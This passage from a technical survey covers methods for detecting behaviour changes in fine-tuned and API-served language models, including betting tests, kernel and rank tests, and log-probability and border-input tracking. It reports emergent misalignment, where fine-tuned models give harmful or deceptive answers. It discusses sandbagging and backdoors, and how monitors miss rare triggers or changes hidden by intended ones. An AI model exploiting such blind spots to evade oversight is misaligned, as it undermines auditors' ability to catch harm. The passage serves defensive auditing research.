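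For the model trained on gender classification, commonsense classification and translation, the test gave three false alarms in 24 runs at each of two tolerances above the model's estimated distance. Richter and colleagues put the probability of such a result at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms at a true rate of 5%, and the probability of three or more is about 12%. Since they tried many combinations of models and tolerances, two such results are little cause for concern, and an underestimated distance could also explain them.

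### The translation comparison

The second case study simulates a developer checking whether a model's translation ability has changed. It compares Llama3-8B-Instruct with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from another developer, so it does not test detection after fine-tuning. The score is BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. Llama 3 averaged 0.168 with a simple prompt and 0.177 with worked examples, and Aya averaged 0.297. With a tolerance of 0.0072, taken from the two prompt styles, the test detected the difference between the models in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

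A follow-up with larger models shows how much the test's result depends on the reference change. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.079 with the simple prompt and 0.121 with worked examples, and Aya-23-35B averaged 0.123. Changing only the prompt gave a tolerance of 0.0604, more than eight times the earlier one. The test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, even though Aya's average was over 50% higher than Llama 3's with the simple prompt. Llama 3's low score with that prompt may come partly from formatting, since Llama 3 models sometimes misread the instruction or added text in English. If so, formatting problems raised the tolerance enough for the test to miss a real difference in scores.

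### What a score can miss

Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger. Under the betting rule, each prompt multiplies the wealth by less than 2, so at least five prompts must reveal the change before the wealth can reach 20. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers the behaviour, the auditor needs about 5,000 prompts on average, even with perfect bets from the first prompt.

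The score also has to be valid. Richter and colleagues name deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and hallucination as behaviours that are hard to score from a prompt and an answer. Random errors are less serious. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. A consistent distortion, such as a classifier that rates everything too low, does little harm if the network can still distinguish the scores. A score that is only correlated with the behaviour is riskier because it may change for unrelated reasons.

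An auditor can monitor several behaviours by giving the network several scores at once, with a single overall tolerance. Setting separate tolerances requires separate tests, with a correction for the number of tests. Averaging the scores into one is a worse option because it dilutes a change in a single behaviour, just as averaging over directions dilutes a change along a single direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, in which fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the share of acceptable answers about self-interest by about 18 percentage points but did not change the overall score.

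In his main experiments, Kaplan fine-tuned two more recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. A second model classified each reply to a new set of questions as acceptable or not. For a yes-or-no score, W1 is the difference between two models' rates of acceptable replies, so his results are also one-dimensional Wasserstein distances.

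He first compared two samples from the same model 40 times. On the self-interest questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, the smallest change he could detect with 80% power ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so more questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would.

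The difference between the fine-tuned models depended heavily on the sampling settings. Qwen can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, the rate of acceptable self-interest answers differed by only 1.2 points between the version trained on 75% harmful answers and a version trained only on correct ones. With reasoning off and the same weights, the difference was 30.4 points. Even a powerful test of scored outputs would have found nothing with reasoning on, because the output distributions were nearly the same.

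Kaplan measured these differences against a model fine-tuned on correct advice, not against the original. This separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and that of Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31. Kaplan treats these two figures as exploratory, but they suggest that an auditor should check how a benign fine-tune changed refusals before using it to set the tolerance for them.

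### Extensions of the betting test

Richter and colleagues' test cannot conclude that a model has stayed the same, and it does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, developed a betting test that can do both for accuracy. They give each prompt an outcome of 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. Four bets run in parallel on whether the average outcome is above or below the tolerance on each side of zero. The developer declares that the model has improved, worsened or changed negligibly when the relevant betting wealth reaches 2/α, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong decision. For a 5% chance, this threshold is 40.

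This test also deals with an imperfect score. A language model judges every prompt, and humans label a selection of prompts to correct the judge's errors. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual selection method, which concentrates on prompts where the judge is unsure, can increase the number of labels needed. The correction divides the judge's error by the probability of choosing the prompt, so one confident mistake on a rarely chosen prompt would cause a huge loss. The test must keep its bets small enough to survive such a loss, even if it never occurs. In their simulations, the usual method needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives. It labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

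Richter and colleagues left open whether an auditor could use fewer queries by choosing the most informative prompts. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) reports that choosing prompts adaptively reduced the number of queries by up to 61% in an audit of a language-model API.

Continuous monitoring needs a further modification to the test, because a long quiet period uses up the auditor's wealth. In the toxicity example, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable disagreements leave the auditor with a wealth of 0.00016. If the model then changed, the auditor would need 35 favourable disagreements in a row to reach 20, compared with nine from a fresh start. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes an e-detector, which starts a new bet with fresh wealth at every time step, so there is always a bet recent enough to respond to a new change.

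### Sliced distances on fine-tuned models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply a sliced or max-sliced Wasserstein distance to a language model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. The closest evidence from fine-tuned models is Richter and colleagues' use of the ordinary Wasserstein distance on toxicity scores, which are one-dimensional and so need no slicing. They used the distance to describe the models and relied on the betting test to decide whether behaviour had changed.

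Related work differs in what it compares, which distance it uses, or what it uses the distance for. SOL, the double-sliced distance that Kornhardt and colleagues developed, compares generated text with reference text. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models that improve themselves, compares current responses with a baseline. One of its warning signals is the W1 distance between their embeddings, but it uses the full distance, without projections. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 models prompt by prompt, treating each response as a cloud of token vectors, but measures the difference with a kernel distance. Over the 496 pairs of models, the result had a rank correlation of 0.98 with a simpler distance based on one vector per response, so using all the token vectors changed the ranking little. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution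 Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the sliced distance as a training objective for compressing language models.

The case for projection-based detection after fine-tuning therefore rests on theory, simulations and experiments on other kinds of data. Richter and colleagues' thirty checkpoints would suit a first direct test, because their toxicity scores already show roughly how much each has changed. A researcher could encode the same outputs, run the sliced and max-sliced tests without the scores, and count how many more prompts each needs than a test that uses the scores. Kaplan's models trained on correct advice could serve as controls, to show how often the tests respond to fine-tuning that adds no harmful content.

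## Detecting changes in models served through an API

Most users reach a language model through an API and see only the text it returns. The provider can fine-tune the model, compress it, edit its hidden instructions or move it to new hardware without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before the company found them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

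Researchers have built several tests for whether a served model has changed at all, and have tried them on fine-tuned models. The results are a baseline for sliced distances to beat, though apparently nobody has tried sliced distances on fine-tuned models.

### Counting matching tokens

The usual starting point is *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models and compares the completions with a string kernel, which measures similarity as the share of positions at which two completions have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

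MMD = similarity within sample 1 + similarity within sample 2 − 2 × similarity between the samples

Each term is an average over pairs of different completions of the same prompt.

As an example, suppose each model completes the same prompt twice and every word is a token. The baseline model writes "I can not help" and "I can not assist". The fine-tuned model writes "I can now help" and "I can now assist".

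1. The two baseline completions match at three of four positions, so their similarity is 0.75. The two fine-tuned completions also have a similarity of 0.75.
2. The four similarities between the models are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, with an average of 0.625.
3. The MMD is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.625 = 0.25.

Four completions are far too few for a permutation test. Four of the six possible labellings give an MMD of 0.25, so the p-value is 0.67.

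Now suppose the fine-tuned model still refuses, but writes "No I can not" and "Sorry I can not". These completions match each other at three positions but match the baseline completions at none, because the extra first word shifts the others by one position. With this kernel, the MMD is 1.5, six times its value when the model switches from refusing to complying, even though the rewording is harmless.

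Gao and colleagues asked each model to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten completions per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. The test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked models and quantised ones, whose weights are stored at lower precision. Its power against a Llama-3 8B fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples (42 optimisation steps) was above 50%, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

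They then audited 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model), through which nine companies were serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the endpoints differed detectably from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

In a replication, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*) used the same kind of prompts and the same completion length to look for 8-bit quantisation, and found the test weaker. On smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the false positive rate. On larger models power was higher, but it fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit models, so its power probably depends a great deal on the model or on the number of completions.

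### Ranking answers against a local copy

An auditor who has the baseline model's weights can use a more efficient test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, once each, and generates 100 answers to every prompt with the local copy.
2. The local copy scores each answer by how predictable it is. A token has rank 1 if it was the most likely next token, rank 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks.
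3. For each prompt, the auditor computes the share of local answers that score below the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. If the models are the same, the 100 shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

This test makes a one-dimensional comparison, like the tests on toxicity scores, but its score measures predictability. It ranks each answer only among answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts add no noise.

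Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the examples, about 16 steps, and had more power than the string kernel with the same 100 API calls. This held for both ordinary instructions and harmful questions and answers. The test could hardly detect 8-bit quantisation in any of three models.

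### Log-probabilities of a single token

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that one token of output is then enough to detect a change in the model. On each of two occasions, the auditor sends the letter "x" ten times, asks for one token each time, and records the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The auditor then averages each candidate's log-probability for each occasion. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

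Such a short request can reveal a change because fine-tuning usually alters all the weights, and the API returns several precise log-probabilities instead of one randomly sampled token. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it with or without LoRA for 1 to 512 steps, using one chat example per step, by deleting weights, or by adding noise to them. They applied it to five models of up to 8 billion parameters and measured each method by its AUC, the probability that an altered model gives a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a comparison of accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and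 the string kernel scored 0.670.

Tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA changes were much harder to detect with every method. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. TinyChange may exaggerate the difficulty, though, because it trains with a learning rate 100 times lower than the one Zhu and colleagues used for LoRA.

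Because the requests were cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable.

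Nobody has confirmed what these changes were. Two providers said they could not share details, and two others did not answer. In one case, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokeniser. The strict threshold should keep false alarms rare, but without confirmed cases we cannot calculate how rare they are.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

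Border inputs bring similar sensitivity to APIs that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token. If one of two tokens leads by δ in the model's raw scores, and the temperature is T, the probability of choosing it over the other is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−δ/T))

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and fine-tuning puts one ahead by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need more than 600,000 samples from each model to detect this with 80% power. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a handful of samples would reveal. If the token had already led by 1, the model would choose it practically every time at the low temperature, both before and after fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the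 signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and falls to zero otherwise.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and numerical noise make them common. To find them, the method, called B3IT, sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose outputs differ. With up to 1,000 prompts, it found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints. With 2,000 prompts and models that had to reason first, the figure was 78%.

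The auditor then takes 50 reference samples from each of five border inputs and, at every later check, three new samples from each. The test statistic is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies), averaged over the five inputs. Suppose the reference samples for each input split evenly between two tokens. Three new samples either split two to one, which gives a distance of 1/6, or all agree, which gives 1/2. If the model hasn't changed, all five inputs reach 1/2 in an average of one in 1,024 checks, whereas a change that breaks all five ties produces 1/2 every time.

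On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The string kernel reached an AUC of 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, B3IT flagged eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

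Border inputs seldom transfer between models, so the auditor may have to search for new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints. It also accumulates evidence over time, much as the betting test does.

### Auditing relay services

A relay resells access to many companies' models through a single API, and can make money by quietly serving a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit relays by asking for simple choices among numbers, letters or colours, for which different models have different habits. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. A chi-squared test gives one p-value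 per question, and the Cauchy combination test merges them through

T = average of tan(π(1/2 − p))

A very small p-value produces a very large term, so one question that reveals a change is enough to detect it. If four questions give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives p = 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In simulations, it could also identify the substitute from the list of candidates. But every substitute was a separately released model, and most of these probably differ from one another far more than a fine-tuned model differs from its baseline.

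### When the model is the same but the outputs differ

All these tests can report a change even when the weights haven't changed. One cause is numerical noise. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions slightly affects the result, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests on the server. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so should be repeatable. The outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text then diverges.

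Noise of this kind sometimes changes the distribution of outputs as well as individual answers. Cai and colleagues report that the string-kernel distance between two deployments of the same model can be quite large, even at a reputable provider. They attribute this to differences in inference software and conclude that nobody can fully trust such tests. Formatting can also change the distribution. Zhu and colleagues found that the string-kernel test flagged one Mistral deployment in every trial because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

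A dated model name also does not guarantee a fixed serving configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent an identical prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times over two months and recorded the code OpenAI uses to identify the serving configuration. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code accounted for at most 18.8% of the responses. The configuration behind a name therefore varies often, although the codes do not show whether behaviour differed.

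Hidden prompts and sampling settings have larger effects. A system prompt that asks for brief answers changes the output distribution just as fine-tuning for brevity would, and a lower temperature concentrates the answers on the most likely wordings. Miao and colleagues ran their audit on unchanged models with altered settings. The audit rejected DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time under instructions about style or format, such as a request for lowercase or JSON answers. It rejected GPT-6 Sol every time under larger changes, such as a new persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and the audit rejected it at most 31% of the time under minor changes.

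Users may well care about such changes, but an auditor would be wrong to attribute them to fine-tuning. The best protection is to run the baseline and fine-tuned models on the same software and hardware, in the same period and with the same settings. If that is impossible, the auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with several acceptable versions of the baseline and report a change only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues did this with two levels of numerical precision. The false positive rate stays at its nominal level because the test against the true version seldom rejects, but power falls.

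### Compared with projection-based distances

The table compares the four general methods with a sliced Wasserstein test. The number of calls is for one check of the served model and excludes stored or local samples.

| Method | Required access | API calls | Evidence on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| String kernel | Text | 250 | Power above 50% after 42 steps |
| Rank test | Text, plus the baseline weights | 100 | Detected within about 16 LoRA steps |
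| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 | Detected after one step |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | 15 | AUC of 0.87 after one step |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Text, plus an encoder | About 1,000 in the earlier Gaussian example | No published result |

Sliced distances would almost certainly be worse at detecting tiny changes than methods that use log-probabilities. They work from sampled text, which contains far less information per request than log-probabilities, and the encoder discards some of that information. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers based on four text encoders to separate the outputs of original and quantised models, using 10,000 training texts from each model. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7% (guessing gives 50%). A projection of similar vectors is unlikely to do much better on a single text. A two-sample test can pool many texts, but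 even if projecting onto some direction gave 51% accuracy, the auditor would need about 9,800 outputs from each model to detect the difference with 80% power.

Projections are a more plausible way to measure differences in meaning. The string kernel treats "I can not help" and "I can now help" as differing by one mismatch in four words, and the log-probabilities after the letter "x" don't show how the model handles a dangerous request. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between string-kernel distance and the difference in accuracy on coding problems (R² = 0.39). In some pairs, both models failed nearly every problem but in different ways, so the distance was large and the accuracy gap small. A contrastive encoder reacts less to wording, but it might also place the two example sentences close together.

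A searched projection is also easier to interpret, because its direction is a clue to what has changed if the sample is large enough that the direction is not just noise. Log-probability tracking and border inputs can show that something has changed, but they give almost no other information. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. The relay audit can suggest which known model is answering, but not how its behaviour differs.

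Price matters mainly for continuous monitoring. At GPT-4.1's rate of $12 per million output tokens, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens cost $3.60, which is easily affordable for an auditor who checks a model once after fine-tuning it. Collecting that many answers every hour for a year would cost about $31,500, compared with $2.20 for border inputs.

### The trouble with detecting every change

An auditor who has just fine-tuned a model already knows that it has changed. Log-probability tracking would confirm this after a single training step on one harmless chat example, and the rank test flagged models trained on ordinary instructions as well as models trained on harmful answers. If 5 of every 100 fine-tuning runs have a dangerous side effect and a test flags all 100, a flagged run has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. Collecting more samples makes this problem worse,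 because a test of exact equality eventually detects any real difference, however trivial.

Adding a tolerance helps only if larger distances tend to mean worse changes. In the string-kernel example, a tolerance high enough to ignore the reworded refusals would also ignore the switch to compliance. A sliced distance could have the same problem if the intended change of style moves the vectors further than the unintended change of behaviour does. TinyChange scores alone are therefore not enough to evaluate sliced distances, since a method can score well by responding to changes that no user would notice.

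Sensitive tests are more useful where nobody expects a change. Even there, someone has to deal with the alarms, and at the rate in the field study, monitoring 1,000 endpoints would produce about 860 a year. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to investigate more thoroughly, which could include scoring outputs or searching for a projection. In an audit of fine-tuning, running border inputs on the baseline endpoint before and after collecting its outputs could help the auditor check that the provider did not change the baseline partway through.

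## From a statistical difference to an unintended behaviour change

Developers fine-tune a model to change its outputs, so a significant result from a calibrated test doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. Searching for the direction that best separates the original model's outputs from the fine-tuned model's makes this problem worse, because the largest change is usually the one the developer wanted.

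Mueller and Jaakkola noticed a similar tendency in their gene study. Three of the ten genes ranked highest by SPARDA, the sparse version of PDA, were also among the ten with the largest differences in mean activity. They describe this as an implicit attraction towards large differences in means over subtler changes. The tendency is only partial, since SPARDA also ranked *Snca* 11th. Even so, a large intended change could easily hide a small unintended one.

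Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be brisker, and this moves every answer by 2 units along one axis of the encoder's space. The training also unintentionally makes 1% of the answers dangerous, which moves those answers by 5 units along a second, perpendicular axis. The average answer then moves by 2 units along the first axis and by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 units along the second, so the direction of the average movement is arctan(0.05/2), or 1.4 degrees, from the first axis. Along that direction, a dangerous answer lies only 5 × sin 1.4° = 0.125 units beyond a harmless one from the same model. If answers ordinarily vary by about 1 unit, this difference would go unnoticed.

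PDA maximises W2, which gives extra weight to long moves, but this hardly helps. If the baseline answers had no spread along the two axes, the squared W2 at an angle a from the intended axis would be

4 cos²a + 0.2 sin a cos a + 0.25 sin²a

which is largest at 1.5 degrees. An auditor who read the answers at the two ends of that line would find leisurely answers at one end and brisk ones at the other, and would conclude that the fine-tuning had worked.

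*Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for monitoring AI agents, leaves this judgement to people. It summarises each agent's actions, turns the summaries into vectors, projects them onto a plane and shows where one group of agents is over-represented. Many of these differences reflect legitimate strategies, so a reviewer has to read samples from the highlighted regions. In the two-axis example, a reviewer could see the dangerous answers as a small, separate cluster if the projection included the second axis.

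### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Corrections for the intended change are easiest to judge on models with a known side effect. For example, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports.

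The trained task is narrow in these experiments and the side effect is broad, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart. The side effect can still be hard to find because it can be uneven or infrequent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as uneven across evaluation questions. In *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained on insecure code gave harmful or toxic completions on only about 4.7% of the evaluation prompts.

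### Removing the intended direction and searching again

If u is a unit vector along the intended change, the auditor can replace every vector x with

x − (u·x)u

and search again. In the two-axis example, this removes the shift of 2 units completely and leaves the dangerous answers 5 units out. Mueller and Jaakkola suggest using several projections in succession as a future extension of PDA. Their rescaling of each gene to the same mean and variance is a related correction, though it acts on every feature separately instead of on one chosen direction.

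The choice of statistic then affects whether the auditor can detect the dangerous answers. With 1,000 outputs per model and a standard deviation of 1 along the second axis, the mean gap of 0.05 is only 1.1 standard errors. But about eight of the fine-tuned model's answers would score above 4, while the baseline model produces such a score about once in 32,000 answers. If the model labels are shuffled at random, the chance that all eight get the same label is below 1%. W2 compares the extremes of the two samples as well as their centres, so it should detect this change much better than a comparison of means.

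The auditor also has to know u. The natural estimate is the observed mean difference, but this includes a little of the unintended change. Removing the estimated direction makes the mean gap zero in every direction, so a second search based on means would find nothing, even though the dangerous answers would still lie nearly 5 units out. An independent estimate of u avoids this problem but has to be accurate, because an error of 3 degrees leaves 2 × sin 3° = 0.10 units of the intended shift, twice the mean effect of the dangerous answers.

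One direction can carry much of the intended effect of narrow fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the baseline and fine-tuned models' activations (internal vectors) on unrelated text. They then reset the fine-tuned model's activations along this average difference to the baseline's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. In the third, resetting along almost any direction was disruptive. These results support the idea of removing a direction, but they don't show that removing it makes side effects easier to see.

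Intended and unintended changes are harder to separate when they point in the same direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked the activations of four open models along seven directions representing traits such as honesty and harmlessness. In Llama and Gemma, nearly every dataset moved the model along the same axis, with a cosine of about 0.98, whether it contained harmless mathematics or harmful medical advice. Removing that axis would leave only about 20% of the length of each movement.

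The small remainder is still informative. Two Llama models had moved equally far along the shared axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Nghiem and colleagues could tell them apart using the full profile of seven movements. But they had labelled examples to learn from, and an auditor searching the remainder without any might not know what to look for.

An auditor might have to remove several directions, and removing each one could also remove part of the unintended change. Before projecting onto the seven traits, Nghiem and colleagues found that the leading principal component explained between 36.9% and 77.9% of the variation among fine-tuning runs, depending on the model. The top five together explained at least 96.9%.

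### Prompts unrelated to the training task

An auditor can also leave the training task out of the prompts. If a developer fine-tunes a model on financial advice, the auditor can ask about cooking, history and programming. Any difference in the answers is then more likely to be a side effect.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The researchers gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots on many subjects, and tried two ways of describing how the answers differed. In the first, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers clustered these descriptions and summarised each cluster as a hypothesis. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations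 down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers fed both models' answers to a third model and looked for the features whose frequency differed most between the two sets of answers.

Both methods showed that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. A judge found this difference on 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%) and identified the correct model every time. So unrelated prompts can reveal an unintended change without a list of harmful requests.

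However, they did not remove the other changes. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68.1 tokens, and the original model's averaged 495.8. A search for the projection that best separates the two models' answers would probably find this difference in length first, because it affects far more answers than the harmful advice does. The shorter answers are also a side effect in a sense, but not the one that matters most for safety.

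Measurements of model activations may explain why unrelated prompts only partly separate the intended change from unintended ones. Minder and colleagues could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning from activations on random web text. Zhang and colleagues found that the directions in which activations moved on training prompts and on evaluation prompts had moderate to high overlap. The intended change spreads beyond its own subject, apparently along some of the same directions as the misalignment.

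### Comparing with a harmless fine-tune

A control can account for changes that any similar fine-tuning would cause. The auditor fine-tunes a second copy of the baseline model on data known to be harmless, using the same task, format and training settings, and then compares the two fine-tuned models.

Nghiem and colleagues compared two versions of a dataset of advice about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and one with safe answers. GPT-4o wrote the safe answers to the same prompts, so the versions differed only in the answers. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of each version, using three random seeds. The rate of misaligned answers was between 7.4% and 26.4% after training on the dangerous version and at most 0.46% after training on the safe version.

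Safe training still moved Llama 72% as far from the original model as dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. A large distance from the original model is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself. The pattern across the seven traits was more useful. Nghiem and colleagues used other datasets to calibrate a monitor that predicts misalignment from this pattern. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

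A control removes the intended change only if it reproduces that change closely. If the control in the two-axis example moves by 1.9 units instead of 2, the leftover 0.1 is again twice the mean effect of the dangerous answers. Different random seeds could easily produce a discrepancy of this size, so the auditor needs several controls to learn how much harmless fine-tunes vary. With 19 controls, an otherwise comparable harmless model would lie further from the baseline than all of them only one time in 20. This gives a 5% test whose null hypothesis is ordinary fine-tuning instead of no change. But the test requires 19 extra models and harmless data for the same task to train them on.

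The control also hides any damage that harmless data causes. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data weakened refusals, and Kaplan saw the same after training on correct medical advice. If both fine-tuned models lose their refusals equally, comparing them won't reveal the loss. An auditor should also compare the fine-tuned model with the original, at least on behaviours such as refusal that fine-tuning commonly damages.

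### How much of the change known quantities explain

An auditor can also measure how much of the total change the intended change accounts for, instead of removing it. Arnold and Lörch (2025) do this in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, which studies how emergent misalignment develops during fine-tuning. They describe quantities such as alignment or verbosity in plain English, have a language model score the outputs for each, and calculate what percentage of the total change in the output distribution each quantity captures. They also found that behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm (the size of the training updates) would suggest.

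Scoring a text, like encoding it as a vector, can lose information about the difference between two models but cannot add any. With a suitable measure of difference, the change in the scores is therefore between 0 and 100% of the change in the full outputs.

These shares can overlap, and they measure the statistical size of a change, not its importance. For example, a baseline model might always give long, safe answers, while the fine-tuned model always gives short ones, 4% of them harmful. The total variation distance between the models is 1, the maximum, because they never give the same answer. Length alone also gives a distance of 1, so it captures 100% of the change. Harmfulness alone gives 0.04, or 4%. An auditor who stopped after finding that length accounts for the full distance would miss the harmful answers.

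A low share for the expected quantities combined is more informative. If tone, length and format together capture only 30% of the change, the auditor has good reason to look for what else changed. But full distributions are hard to compare, so an estimate of the total change may be too low, which would make the explained share look too high.

### Rare behaviour

If a fine-tuned model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no example of the misbehaviour 37% of the time, since 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. No analysis of a sample without an example can reveal the behaviour. It takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

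A permutation test cannot detect a change from a single bad answer. Even if the encoder and direction separate the bad answers perfectly from all the others, shuffling gives all k bad answers the same label with probability of about 2 × (1/2)^k. This first falls below 5% when k = 6, so the auditor needs about 6,000 answers from each model on average. An advantage of scoring outputs over measuring distances is that a reader or a classifier could recognise a single dangerous answer.

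Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how to measure much rarer behaviour when the auditor has the token probabilities of both models. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test. Two thousand outputs usually contain no failure, which puts the rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence but does not show whether the fine-tuning reduced it. The method, ALE, works in three steps:

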